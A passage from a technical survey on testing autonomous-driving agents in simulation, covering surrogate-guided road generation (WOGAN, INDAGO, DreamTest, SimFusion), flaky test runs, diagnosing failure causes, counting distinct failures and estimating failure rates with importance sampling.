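The table assumes 300 data runs and a fitting time equal to 10 runs.

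| Failing share without surrogate | Failing share with surrogate | Runs saved per failure | Failures needed to repay 310 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 80 | 4 |
| 10% | 20% | 5 | 62 |
| 38% | 60% | 1.0 | 322 |

A surrogate is therefore most useful when failures are rare, provided that the training data includes enough failures, or enough variation in a graded score, to learn from. The formula assumes that the runs used to collect training data find no failures. If those runs use random roads, they also find failures at the ordinary rate, so the surrogate gives a net saving in simulator runs sooner.

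### WOGAN: learning during the search

WOGAN collects its own data during the test session. The version that Peltomäki and colleagues tested on BeamNG.AI first runs 60 random roads, each described by five curvatures, and then trains three neural networks. The analyser predicts a road's score, which here is the largest share of the car that is outside the lane at any point in the run. The generator turns random numbers into a road. The critic learns to distinguish generated roads from a sample of roads already driven, and the generator learns to make this harder.

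WOGAN sorts the driven roads into ten bins by score and draws 32 roads for each training batch, favouring those with high scores, so the generator learns to imitate high-scoring roads. Low-scoring roads have a reasonable chance of being drawn early in the session but little chance later. Peltomäki and colleagues expected this design to produce more varied roads than a generator trained only to maximise the predicted score, which could succeed by repeating one good road.

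The analyser then decides which generated road to run. The first valid candidate needs a predicted score of at least 0.95, and the threshold falls by 5% with each further valid candidate, so a road with a predicted score of 0.5 would be accepted only as the fourteenth valid candidate or later. After each run, WOGAN adds the result to its data and retrains all three networks.

In two hours, random sampling averaged 8.7 failures in 338 runs, or 2.6%, while WOGAN averaged 31.3 failures in 254 runs. If WOGAN's 60 initial roads failed at the random rate, about 15% of its remaining roads failed, roughly six times the random rate.

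WOGAN spent about 5 seconds between runs, nearly all of it checking whether candidate roads were valid. Everything else, including training, took only 0.15 seconds. The validity checks are the main reason WOGAN tested fewer roads than random sampling. Its failures were also less varied, with a median distance between failing roads of 11.5, compared with 16.4 for random sampling.

### INDAGO: learning from the agent's training

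A developer can sometimes train a failure predictor without extra simulator runs. Agents trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards, drive thousands of roads before testing begins. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) presents INDAGO, a tool that learns to predict failures from the log of those drives.

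Their driving agent steers from camera images in the simulator DonkeyCar. Twelve instruction-value pairs describe each road. For example, "straight, 2", "angle, 15.2" and "left, 3" produce two straight units and then three units that each turn left by 15.2 degrees, a total of 45.6 degrees. The agent drove 11,274 roads during training. The researchers discarded the first 30% because the agent was still acting almost at random, which made those drives a poor guide to the finished agent's behavior. The remaining drives included only 194 failures. When training the classifier, the researchers gave each failure about 40 times the weight of a pass so that it couldn't do well by predicting a pass for every road.

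INDAGO then changes a road step by step to raise its predicted chance of failure. Because the classifier is a neural network, INDAGO can compute the slope of this prediction with respect to each road parameter, and it changes the parameter with the largest slope. The slopes can guide the search even though the training outcomes are only passes and failures, but how well they guide it depends on the classifier's accuracy.

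Each method below proposed 100 roads. A road counted as a failure only if the agent failed on it in more than half of ten runs.

| Method | Failures per 100 roads |
|---|---|
| Random roads | 1 |
| Highest prediction from a large random sample | 5 |
| Hill climbing from logged failures | 11 |
| Rerunning logged failures | 13 |
| Genetic algorithm from logged failures | 42 |

The classifier was weak. On held-out roads, only 25% of its predicted failures were real, and it identified only 12% of the failures. Biagiola and Tonella chose to favour precision over finding every failure, because false alarms waste runs. But rerunning logged failures, which requires no classifier, did about as well as hill climbing. Much of hill climbing's success may therefore have come from its starting roads.

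The genetic algorithm's 42 failures were also less varied than they might appear, because the agent failed in much the same way on roads that looked different. The researchers grouped the failures by road shape and by the car's path, and measured how evenly each method's failures were spread over the groups, with 100% meaning a perfectly even spread. The genetic algorithm scored 98% on road shape but only 13% on the car's path, while hill climbing scored 84% and 87%.

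INDAGO also took 30 seconds to search for each road it proposed, about as long as one drive, so random testing could try roughly twice as many roads in the same time.

Biagiola and Tonella also tested an agent trained on easier roads, whose log contained only 13 failures after the early drives were removed. They replaced the classifier with a model that predicts peak cross-track error, so it could learn from near misses. Hill climbing from random roads then found 10 failures per 100 roads, compared with 3 using the classifier and 2 from rerunning logged failures.

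### DreamTest: predicting the whole drive

INDAGO's classifier uses only the road and the outcome, although the log also contains every image, action and reward. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this extra information to train a world model, which learns to predict how a drive develops from one moment to the next.

DreamTest first turns the road parameters into a starting state. At each step, one part of the model predicts the agent's next action, and a recurrent network combines that action with the current state and the road to produce the next state. Other parts predict the next image, the reward, whether the drive ends at this step and whether it ends in failure. This requires neither the simulator nor the real agent, because the model has learned to imitate both. The model repeats the process several times for each road, with random variation between runs, to produce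 a set of imagined drives.

The score of one imagined drive is

sum over t of (chance that the drive ends at step t) × (predicted chance of failure at step t).

Suppose a drive has a 10% chance of ending at the first step and, if it continues, a 50% chance of ending at the second, and the model stops after the third. The three weights are 0.10, 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the remaining 0.45. If the predicted chances of failure are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3, the score is 0.02 + 0.405 + 0.135 = 0.56. DreamTest averages the scores of the imagined drives and uses the result to rank roads.

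Xu and colleagues scored the rankings by the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as more roads are selected from the top of the ranking. Precision is the share of selected roads that fail, and recall is the share of all failing roads that are selected. A perfect ranking has an area of 1, and a random ranking has an area equal to the failure rate, about 0.115 for these DonkeyCar roads.

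DreamTest scored 0.393, and the second-best predictor, a polynomial model from SAMOTA, scored 0.263. SAMOTA is an earlier surrogate-based tool for testing driving systems. The comparison also included SAMOTA's Gaussian process and its network of radial basis functions (bumps centred on chosen points), as well as INDAGO's two predictors. On the 20% of roads with the most total curvature, DreamTest scored 0.475 and the polynomial scored 0.329.

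The researchers drew 3,000 random roads, each with 24 parameters, ranked them by the average prediction of ten DreamTest models and simulated the top 50. They found 12.2 new failures on average, against 6.8 for the best rival ensemble with any search method they tried. With a single model the lead was much smaller, 7.7 against 6.3. Averaging ten models helped DreamTest a lot but didn't help the polynomial, which found 5.4 new failures as an ensemble. Retraining the polynomial on the same roads gave identical scores to three decimal places, so its models probably made few independent mistakes for averaging to remove.

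Much of DreamTest's accuracy comes from the imagined drives. When Xu and colleagues predicted failure directly from the trained model's representation of the road, without imagining a drive, the area fell from 0.393 to 0.177. When they imagined drives of half the usual length, the area was 0.293.

The imagined drives were not very accurate. After 30 steps, their error was 0.55 in standardised units, compared with 0.60 for always predicting the average training drive. But their lengths had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the lengths of the real drives. A DonkeyCar drive ends when the car leaves the road, so predicting roughly when that happens may help the ranking more than predicting the car's exact path.

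### Logged outcomes that no longer hold

An agent keeps changing during training, so by the end it may pass a road that it failed early on. Xu and colleagues ran the finished agent again on 5,162 logged DonkeyCar roads, and the outcome changed on 518 (10%). The agent passed 227 roads that it had previously failed and failed 291 that it had passed.

This 10% understates the problem for a tester who cares about failures. About 590 of the rerun roads were failures in the log, and nearly four in ten of those did not fail again. The finished agent failed roughly 660 roads, 44% of which were passes in the log. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because DonkeyCar runs don't repeat exactly and each road was rerun only once. Rerunning a sample of the changed roads ten times each would help separate chance from real changes in the agent.

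Stale outcomes affect both the training and the evaluation of a surrogate. Measured against the new outcomes, DreamTest still scored higher than the polynomial, 0.422 to 0.304. A tester who doesn't have time to rerun a whole log should at least rerun the failures before using them as starting roads. At 30 seconds a run, rerunning the failures here would take about five hours, compared with 43 hours for all 5,162 roads.

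### Finding the same failures again

A search that starts from known failures can return those same failures. The starting roads already have high predicted scores, so a genetic algorithm that keeps its best roads will keep them unless a changed road scores higher. Using DreamTest's predictions, the genetic algorithm produced an average of 36.8 failures in 50 DonkeyCar runs, but 33.0 of these were exact copies of logged failures and only 3.8 were new. Ranking random roads produced far fewer failures in total but three times as many new ones.

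A more accurate surrogate can make this worse. DreamTest's rankings were much more accurate than those of INDAGO's cross-track-error predictor, but with the genetic algorithm it found fewer new failures than that predictor, which found 6.7. Xu and colleagues suggest that DreamTest identified the area around each known failure so precisely that the search stayed there, while noisier predictions let the search drift away.

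The 42 failures that INDAGO's genetic algorithm found may also include copies, because Biagiola and Tonella counted every failure, even those already in the log. The narrow range of car paths is consistent with copies but doesn't prove that there were any.

Removing exact copies still leaves near-copies. Xu and colleagues count a road as new unless all its parameters match a logged failure to four decimal places, so changing one angle by a thousandth of a degree makes a road new. They therefore also grouped the new failures by cross-track error over time. The genetic algorithm's new failures fell into 1.1 groups on average, compared with 4.8 for those from ranking.

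Hill climbing from known failures was also slow. It took 30 to 40 hours to propose and run 50 roads, because many of the starting roads were close to being invalid and the program repeatedly failed to find a valid change. Ranking took 25 to 30 minutes.

### Checking the random baseline

The random baseline in the DreamTest experiments is hard to reconcile with the failure rate on the logged roads. Random DonkeyCar roads produced fewer than one new failure per 50 runs, and the best method without a surrogate averaged 0.7, or 1.4% of roads. But when the researchers reran the logged roads, the finished agent failed on 12.8% of them. At that rate, 50 random roads should produce about six failures. Counting only new failures probably doesn't explain the gap, because a random road is very unlikely to match a logged one exactly.

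Chance can't explain such a large difference over ten repetitions. The logged roads may have been harder than those from the random generator, but Xu and colleagues don't explain the gap. Biagiola and Tonella's agent also failed on only about 1% of random roads, though under a stricter definition of failure.

If random sampling finds about six failures in 50 runs, DreamTest found only twice as many, and the best rival surrogates did no better than random. If random sampling finds 0.7, DreamTest found 17 times as many.

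The failure rate on random roads also determines whether DreamTest saves time. Each of its ten models takes about an hour to train. If the rate is 1.4%, finding 12.2 failures at random would take about 870 runs, or seven hours, and DreamTest would save more time than its training took by the second test session. If the rate is 12.8%, the same search would take 95 runs, or 48 minutes, and DreamTest would need about 30 sessions to recover the training time. The developer would also need new models after retraining the agent. Running 100 new random roads takes less than an hour and would show which rate applies.

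### Choosing from roads that already exist

Developers can also use a surrogate to choose among existing roads, since they may not have time to run every test in a large set after each change to the agent. The 2025 and 2026 tool competitions were about selecting and ordering such tests.

Because a selector cannot create new roads, it can't push the road parameters into regions with little training data. It can still choose roads whose predicted scores are too high, but it has fewer opportunities to do so.

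The order of the bends affects whether the car fails, so Güllü and colleagues used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes the bends in sequence and can carry information from one to the next.

About 38% of randomly selected runs failed in 2025, so even a perfect selector could raise the share of failures by a factor of only 2.6. Random selection would find the first failure after 2.6 runs on average, so predictions can save very little time for someone who needs only one. They're more useful for finding many failures quickly, or different kinds of failure.

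Ordering needs a measure that rewards early failures. One standard choice is the average percentage of faults detected. If m of n roads fail, and they appear at positions T₁ to T_m, it is

1 − (T₁ + … + T_m)/(nm) + 1/(2n).

If two of five roads cause failures, the measure is 0.8 when those two come first and 0.2 when they come last. Random orders average 0.5. The measure counts every failing road as a separate fault, so an order that begins with ten nearly identical failures scores as well as one that begins with ten different ones. It also uses each road's position in the order and ignores driving time, although long roads take more time to drive.

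### Combining a cheap simulator with a costly one

A simpler simulator can replace some runs of a more detailed one. Sorokin and colleagues' SimFusion tool predicts whether the two will produce the same test outcome. The simpler simulators provide the agent with the true positions of objects instead of simulated sensor data, and use simple formulas for the car's motion. They ran each test between 1.8 and 4 times faster than the detailed ones.

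The researchers first ran 592 scenarios in both kinds of simulator, recorded whether the verdicts matched, and trained a classifier on the results to predict agreement. During the search, SimFusion runs a scenario in the simulator that needs less compute only if the predicted chance of agreement is above 0.8. Otherwise it uses the other simulator. The search continues from the resulting score, whichever simulator produced it.

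The simulators agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system, Autoware Mini, and 62.3% for the other, FrenetiX. Nearly all of this agreement was on scenarios that the driving system passed. Both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios, and the lightweight simulators caught at most about a quarter of the failures that the more compute-intensive ones found. A high agreement rate therefore doesn't mean the lightweight simulator is good at finding failures.

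In the same session time, SimFusion found an average of 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as a search that used only the compute-intensive simulator, with 31% fewer runs of that simulator (3,085 against 4,500). The session time excludes the later runs that confirmed the failures.

These tests varied traffic and speeds but not road shape. In one, a pedestrian crossed in front of the car. In another, a slower car cut in. The third was a lane change on a straight highway, where the search could also vary the number of lanes.

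Sorokin and colleagues' own comparison suggests that most of SimFusion's gain came from mixing the simulators, and only a small part from the agreement classifier that they credit. For Autoware Mini, SimFusion found only 17% more failures than choosing the simulator at random did, and for FrenetiX only 22% more. Random choice must therefore have found roughly 1.8 and 2.2 times as many failures, respectively, as the more compute-intensive simulator alone.

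Faster runs don't fully explain this benefit. In the cut-in scenario, searching with the faster simulator alone found no confirmed failures. SimFusion ran slightly fewer tests than the search that used only the slower simulator, yet it found 177 failures per session, compared with 129. The researchers suggest that the two simulators give the search different landscapes, which might help it move on from regions where it would get stuck using only one.

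The faster simulator also misses some failures. The researchers took a sample of scenarios that had passed in it and reran them in the slower simulator, where 20% failed for the pedestrian scenario and 16% for FrenetiX. A tester can estimate how often failures are missed by rerunning a random sample of the faster simulator's passes in every session.

Collecting the paired training runs for the pedestrian scenario took 7.4 hours. Sorokin and colleagues spread this time over six sessions, which raised the average time per failure from 44 to 62 seconds. With a single three-hour session, the average would be about 152 seconds, slightly worse than the 142 seconds for the slower simulator alone. With two sessions, it would fall to about 98 seconds, so SimFusion starts to save time overall during the second session.

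The same approach could work for road shape if the agent steers from state readings, since a simple vehicle model can supply those quickly. A network like Dave-2 needs camera images, so even the faster simulator would have to render the road. Simpler images would take less time to render but could change how the network steers, and the two simulators might then give different results on many more roads.

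## Deciding whether a failure is real and what the failures show

A search ends with a list of roads on which the agent failed, usually after a single drive on each. Some of these failures come from the agent, and others from the simulator, the road or the rule that recorded the failure. The tester can sort them by rerunning the agent on each road, trying a different driver on it, changing the simulator and finally changing the car. The quickest checks come first so that fewer roads need the slow ones.

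### Running the road again

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 roads well, but chance variation in the simulator makes 1% of the drives fail. A search that drives each road once will report about ten failures, none of them due to the agent. A search for the highest score favours such chance results. If the peak cross-track error on every road averages 0.50 m and varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.08 m, the highest of the 1,000 results will be about 0.76 m, which is over the failure limit of 0.75 m. Reruns of that road will still average 0.50 m. A genetic algorithm that never reruns its best roads will keep that road and build new ones from it.

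A test is flaky if its result changes between runs when nothing else has changed. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) ran each random test ten times and counted how often the verdict changed. *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin) did the same with other agents. The first five rows of the table show the first paper's lane-keeping results, and the last two show the second paper's results.

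| Agent and simulator | Contents of a test | Tests | Changed over ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamNG.AI in BeamNG | A road only | 1,000 | 9 (0.9%) |
| BeamNG.AI in BeamNG | Traffic, objects and weather | 1,000 | 669 (67%) |
| Built-in controller in CARLA | Traffic, objects and weather | 1,000 | 60 (6%) |
| Pylot, built from several networks, in CARLA | Traffic, objects and weather | 1,000 | 12 (1.2%) |
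| Transfuser, a single network, in CARLA | Traffic, objects and weather | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| TransFuser++, a later version, in CARLA | Short routes with one hazard each | 220 | 96 (44%) |
| Built-in network in MetaDrive | Random roads with traffic | 1,000 | 3 (0.3%) |

The last two rows include any scenario in which the number of rule violations changed between runs, even if it failed every time, such as one with one collision on some runs and two on others. Most of the variation in CARLA involved collisions with other vehicles and driving too slowly. The number of lane departures hardly varied.

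Tests of road shape alone therefore seem fairly repeatable. Birchler and colleagues found that 1% to 5% of their tests were flaky, depending on the definition of failure, and discarded them. But the 0.9% in the first row was measured on a rule-based agent, using a score that averages the car's position over the whole drive and so may not change much when the car briefly crosses the line. None of these studies tested a camera-based network on an empty road, so a tester with an agent like Dave-2 should measure flakiness directly. Osikowicz and colleagues suggest running at least 30 random scenarios ten times each before the main experiment. For roads, these runs would take about three hours.

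Reruns also affect comparisons between search tools. In the second set-up in the table, Amini and colleagues found 240 failing tests when they ran each test once and 669 when they ran each one ten times and kept the worst result. Since 669 is also the number of tests whose verdict changed, no test seems to have failed all ten times. A tool that reruns its roads and keeps the worst result will appear to find more failures than one that doesn't, even if both propose the same roads.

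The right number of reruns depends on which failures the tester wants to keep. Biagiola and Tonella required the agent to fail in more than half of ten runs. This removes nearly all chance failures, but it would also remove most roads like the invented road C, where the car left its lane on 7 of 20 drives. Such a road would meet the requirement only about 9% of the time, although leaving the lane on one drive in three is a serious fault. Requiring at least two failures in ten reruns would keep about 91% of such roads and only 0.4% of sound roads. The original drive shouldn't count towards the ten, because the search selected the road for that result.

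These calculations assume that the runs are independent. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) distinguishes tests that vary at random from tests whose outcome depends on something left over from earlier runs, such as memory that the simulator hasn't cleared. It suggests the turning point test to tell them apart. The tester lists the peak errors in the order of the runs and counts the values that are higher than both neighbours or lower than both. Twenty independent runs should have about 12 such values, while a steady drift produces far fewer. Restarting the simulator before every run usually removes the dependence.

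### Finding where two runs part

If the verdict changes between runs, the tester can compare the recordings to find where the runs began to differ. Osikowicz and colleagues wrote each drive as an alternating list of sensor readings and actions, and looked for the first item that differed between two runs. The variation comes from the simulator if that item is a sensor reading, and from the agent if it is an action.

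All 220 CARLA scenarios diverged between runs, 217 of them within the first three sensor readings, so the simulator probably set up the scene slightly differently each time. In MetaDrive, only 71 of 1,500 scenarios diverged, and the agent's action was the first difference in 9 of them. In other systems, the agent can be the main source of divergence. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) includes the case of a lift controller that uses a randomised algorithm inside a fully repeatable simulator.

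A simulator's records may not show why two runs of the same test differ. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) points out that CARLA doesn't record how many vehicles and pedestrians it managed to place in the scene. Two runs can therefore have different traffic with no record of the difference. Testing on an empty road avoids this problem, but timing and rounding can still differ between runs.

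A flaky road can still be worth keeping. Amini and colleagues watched recordings of 40 flaky tests and found only one that broke the laws of physics, in which the streets disappeared and the car was no longer on the ground. In 11 tests a vehicle became unstable, for example by suddenly spinning, and in the other 28 the runs differed in ordinary ways. They recommend discarding only tests that break the laws of physics. If a car clears an obstacle on one run and clips it on the next, the tester learns that the car has little margin. Some simulators also add sensor noise on purpose. If the agent fails only under some of that noise, the tester should save the random seed and keep the failure.

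### Trying a reference driver

If a failure recurs in the reruns, the tester can put a different driver on the same road. A simple rule-based controller is enough, as in the test of bent roads for trajectory predictors. If the controller stays in its lane, the car and its tyres can follow the road.

The reference driver needs the same car, starting speed and freedom to brake as the agent. If the reference driver gets round a bend only by slowing down, the agent's failure there counts against it only if it could have slowed down too.

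A road may still be fair even if the reference driver fails on it. BeamNG.AI, for example, failed on more than a third of the roads in tests by Güllü and colleagues, which let it drive at up to 120 km/h. To check the road, the tester can lower the reference driver's speed in steps. If it still leaves the lane at walking pace, the road probably has a geometric fault, such as a bend tighter than the car can steer. If it passes at a lower speed, and the agent had enough room to slow to that speed, the road was fair.

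A controller that reads the map may get through a bend that an agent with only a camera couldn't see in time. The bend may have been outside the camera's image until the car was almost in it. A person could check this by driving the simulator from the same camera view. Several people would be better than one, since a single driver might fail only because the simulator is unfamiliar.

### Changing the simulator, then the car

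A failure that appears in two simulators is less likely to come from a fault in either. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* builds this check into the search by running each test in more than one simulator and looking for tests that score as failures in all of them, with similar scores. The idea is that these tests are also less likely to be flaky.

Requiring two simulators to agree discards any failure that only the better one can reproduce. If one simulator models a tyre losing grip and the other always gives tyres perfect grip, a skid will appear only in the first. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* cites several studies in which the same test gave inconsistent results across simulators. When simulators disagree, testers should therefore look more closely at the recordings rather than automatically reject the failure.

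Before moving to a second simulator, the tester should check that both simulators build the same road. One may draw a smooth spline through the road points while the other joins them with straight lines, and lane widths or the camera's height may differ. The tester can check this in minutes by comparing the two centre lines and a few images taken from the same positions.

The tester can next vary the car's mass, tyre grip and steering delay in the simulator and count how many versions fail. If an agent fails on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.70 but passes at 0.69 and 0.71, the failure depends on an accidental combination of settings and may never occur on a real road. A failure that persists from 0.6 to 0.8 is a better candidate for a physical test.

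A small physical car is safer to test than a full-size one, but it can't match both the full-size car's timing and its sideways acceleration at once. At one-tenth scale, the 40 m bend in the running example has a radius of 4 m. To keep the same sideways acceleration, the small car has to travel at 15/√10, or about 4.7 m/s. It then passes through the bend in about a third of the time, so a 0.1-second delay between image and steering has the same effect as a 0.32-second delay in the full-size car. Slowing the small car to 1.5 m/s restores the timing but cuts the sideways acceleration to a tenth, so the tyres will hardly ever slip. A slow small car can therefore test how the agent sees and steers on a given road shape, but testing failures that depend on grip requires a fast small car or a full-size car on a test track.

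### Telling the causes apart

The checks have to be read together, because no single one identifies the cause. The table gives the usual pattern for each.

| Cause | Reruns | Reference driver | Second simulator | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness of the agent | Fails on all or some | Passes | Agent fails there too | Steering goes wrong while the images look normal |
| Fault in the simulated physics | Fails on all or some | Often fails too | Agent passes | The car moves in a way that the forces on it can't explain |
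| Fault in the renderer | Usually fails on all | Passes if it uses the map | Agent passes | The images contain a gap, flicker or misplaced marking |
| Road that no driver could follow | Fails on all | Fails, even after braking | Agent fails there too | Curvature exceeds the friction or steering limit |
| Wrong failure test | Same verdict each time | May receive the same verdict | Same verdict if the test is the same | The recording contradicts the verdict |

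A weak agent and a faulty renderer are the hardest causes of failure to tell apart, because in both cases the agent steers badly while a reference driver that doesn't use the images does well. The tester can take the images from just before the car drifted, correct the suspected rendering fault and feed them to the network again. If the steering angle changes from wrong to right, the rendering fault probably caused the failure. The agent may still be weak, though, if the fault was something like a gap in the lane markings, which also occurs on real roads.

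Faults in the test itself are easy to overlook. *SensoDat* (2024), a dataset of simulated drives, warns that flaky results can come from the test code alone. Osikowicz and colleagues mention a known fault in the collision detector of the CARLA version they used. Faulty tests can also hide failures, as when BeamNG.AI reversed towards a nearby target and the simulator recorded a pass, so testers should also watch a sample of the passing drives.

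### Counting different failures

After these checks, the tester may have a hundred real failures with only a few causes. There are three common ways to count distinct failures, and each requires a choice of scale.

A feature map counts the cells that contain at least one failure, so the count depends on the width of the cells. Suppose the agent fails on six single bends with curvatures of 0.0252, 0.0258, 0.0262, 0.0290, 0.0294 and 0.0303. If the cells start at 0.025, a width of 0.001 gives four different failures, 0.002 gives two, and 0.006 gives one. The position of the cell borders also affects which failures count as different. With the narrowest cells, 0.0258 and 0.0262 count as different, while 0.0252 and 0.0258 count as the same although they are further apart.

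Clustering avoids fixed borders by grouping failures that lie close together. If the tester links any two bends whose curvatures differ by at most 0.0005, the same six bends form four groups. A limit of 0.0007 gives three groups, and a limit of 0.001 gives two.

Clustering the driven paths instead of the road shapes gets closer to the cause of the failures. For example, the failing roads found by INDAGO's genetic algorithm were spread almost evenly over the groups of road shapes, but the car's paths were nearly all alike. To cluster the paths, the tester might take the cross-track error over the last 30 m before each failure, line up the error curves at the moment the car left its lane, and group those that stay within 10 cm of each other. The tester also has to decide whether to treat failures on a left bend and on its mirror image as the same, since they may well have different causes for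 an agent that drives in the right-hand lane from a camera.

The third measure is the average distance between pairs of failing roads. It needs no cells or groups, but it can be higher for a set of repeated roads than for a varied one. If a set contains 50 copies of one road and 50 copies of another, with a distance of 100 m between the two roads, the average over all pairs is about 51 m. A hundred different roads spaced evenly between those two would average only 34 m. The repeated roads score higher because about half of the pairs compare the two extremes. Measuring the distance from each road to its nearest neighbour makes the repetition visible, because that distance is zero for every copy. But a distance measured on the map can also be large for two roads that differ only in one early curvature.

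A tester who compares two tools should therefore fix the scale before seeing the results, then repeat the count at half and double that scale. If the order of the tools changes, the tester can't yet say which one finds more varied failures. Tools that found more failures will tend to fill more cells, so it helps to draw the same number of failures at random from each.

### What failing roads have in common

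Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues studied what makes a road difficult, using 6,122 drives by BeamNG.AI from SensoDat, which contains more than 32,000 roads from three generators. They described each drive by 19 features of the road and 181 features of the car's behaviour, such as steering and stability control.

Instance space analysis places every drive on a flat map so that similar drives lie close together and failures separate from passes. It first keeps only the features that correlate with the outcome, which left 16 of the 200 in this study. It then groups features that carry similar information, tries combinations with one feature from each group, and keeps the combination that best predicts the outcome. Finally, it finds the flat projection that preserves as much as possible of both the features and the outcomes.

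The final set had five road features and five driving features. The table shows how some features correlate with failure, including the number of left turns, which the method dropped at the grouping stage.

| Feature | Correlation with failure |
|---|---|
| Length of the road | −0.71 |
| Number of left turns | −0.59 |
| Variation in turn angles | −0.42 |
| Largest turn angle | −0.35 |
| Highest altitude of the car | 0.47 |
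| Largest steering input | 0.44 |
| Variation in stability control activity | 0.35 |

Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues conclude from the map that a typical failing road has a long straight followed by a sharp bend. The car gathers speed on the straight and then has to steer abruptly. They suggest that the car leans as it turns, which would explain the altitude readings. The pattern of a straight followed by a bend agrees with what Güllü and colleagues found, that the order of the bends matters more than their number or average sharpness.

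The strongest correlation, between shorter roads and failures, is surprising because a longer road gives the car more chances to fail. Length may reflect something about how the three generators build roads, in which case the correlation could disappear on roads from a fourth. Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues say that length doesn't directly affect how the car drives. The driving features also need careful interpretation because they summarise the whole drive, including the moment of failure. A large steering input, for example, may be the car's attempt to recover after it had already gone wide.

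The study also trained classifiers to predict test outcomes. The best was a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), which had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.92 when it used both road and driving features. Driving features exist only after a test has run, although the paper presents this result as prediction without running the test. With road features alone, the results were still good, with a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.87.

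That precision applies to a set in which half the roads fail. By these figures, the classifier wrongly flags about 8.5% of passing roads. If 5% of new roads fail, about 35% of the flagged roads would be real failures, and if 1% fail, about 9% would be. Simulating the flagged roads first would still find failures at seven to nine times the rate of picking roads at random, provided the new roads resemble the old ones.

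### Estimating how often the agent fails

The share of roads on which an agent fails in a guided search depends on how the tool chose the roads, so it isn't the agent's failure rate. In the 2024 competition, the same agent failed on 46% of OptAngle's valid roads and 14% of CRAG's.

To estimate a rate, the tester has to define a population of roads and draw from it at random. If the true rate is p, the chance that 300 independent roads all pass is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

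p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099,

so after 300 passes the 95% upper limit is about 1%. For other numbers of roads, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number driven. If one of the 300 fails, it rises to about 1.6%.

This is a weak guarantee. If each road is 200 m long, the 300 roads total 60 km, and the limit corresponds to one failure every 20 km. Showing that the agent fails on fewer than one road in a million would take three million passing runs, or more than three years at 35 seconds each.

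Importance sampling needs fewer runs because it tests difficult roads more often than they occur in ordinary use. It then gives those results less weight to compensate. Each result's weight is p(θ)/q(θ), where p is now the probability density of road θ in ordinary use and q is its density in the test. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a suitable q, which it uses to find failures. A fraction ε of the tests comes from ordinary conditions, and the rest from ordinary conditions that a surrogate has flagged as risky.

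Suppose the surrogate flags 1% of ordinary bends, a tenth of those fail, and no other bends do. The true failure rate is then 0.1%. With ε = 0.5, the test density of a flagged bend is

0.5p + 0.5p/0.01 = 50.5p,

so its weight is 1/50.5, or 0.0198. An unflagged bend has a weight of 2. In 300 runs the tester would expect about 15 failures. The raw share, 5%, is fifty times too high, but the weighted estimate is

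15 × 0.0198/300 ≈ 0.001,

or 0.1%, with a standard error of about 0.025%. Plain random sampling would need about 16,000 runs for the same accuracy.

The estimate becomes much worse if the surrogate misses some failures. A single failure on an unflagged bend would add 2/300, or 0.67%, to an estimate of 0.1%. If the tester had set ε to zero to save runs, the tests could never have found that failure, and nothing in the results would show that the estimate was too low.

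Having many road parameters causes a different problem, because each road's weight is then a product of many factors. Suppose each parameter follows a normal distribution in ordinary use and the tester shifts every one by a standard deviation towards harder roads. The weights become so uneven that N runs are only about as informative as N/e^d equally weighted ones, where d is the number of parameters. With one parameter, 300 runs are equivalent to about 110. With five they are equivalent to about 2, and with nine to less than one, so the result depends on a few roads with huge weights. The mixture with ordinary roads prevents this, since no weight can exceed 1/ε. But it saves runs only if the surrogate can identify the failing region, which becomes harder as parameters are added. Failures may also be too rare to train the surrogate. Yang and colleagues mention data with more than a million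 passes for each failure.

All these estimates depend on the population chosen at the start. A failure rate measured on randomly generated roads doesn't apply to a city's roads, and a rate measured in simulation is affected by the simulator's errors.

### When a search finds nothing

If a guided search tests the agent on 300 roads and finds no failure, that doesn't establish the 1% limit, because the roads are neither independent nor drawn from ordinary driving. The result shows only that the agent drove those roads without failing, and that this search, with its encoding, score and starting roads, found no failure within its budget.

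Finding no failures may reflect a poor search. In the 2023 competition, at least four in five of Spirale's sessions with Dave-2 must have found no failures, while CRAG averaged 6.0 failures in the same time. A tester who had used only Spirale might have thought that Dave-2 was safe on these roads.

A tester can check the search by weakening the agent on purpose, for example by delaying its steering by 0.2 seconds, and confirming that the search finds the resulting failures. If it finds them in nine sessions out of ten, a later session that finds no failures in the original agent is some evidence against faults of that size and kind. The highest score in a session also helps show how close the search came to a failure. If the limit is 0.75 m, a search whose best road reached 0.72 m came close, while one whose best road reached 0.30 m may have stalled, or the agent may be good. Running 300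 random roads as well would put an upper limit on the failure rate for such roads, which the search can't do.

### What testers in industry ask for

In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) asked practitioners at one car manufacturer what they needed from research on testing. Four of them proposed 12 questions, and five people, most of whom hadn't written the questions, rated them from 1 to 5. Two questions tied for first at 4.40. One was how testing should change when a single network replaces a chain of separate modules, and the other was how to argue that testing of such a system is complete. The credibility of simulation came next, at 4.20.

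The researchers then searched for work on the two leading questions and selected 17 of 1,389 papers. Sixteen generate critical scenarios, mostly by changing traffic, pedestrians or images, and none is listed as changing the shape of the road. Only one deals with completeness. Twenty-one practitioners discussed the papers and found most of them promising, but doubted that many of the scenarios were realistic. They also worried that even simple scenarios have a great many parameters, and that their own tools couldn't yet run such searches, partly because many of their scenarios are recordings they can't freely alter.

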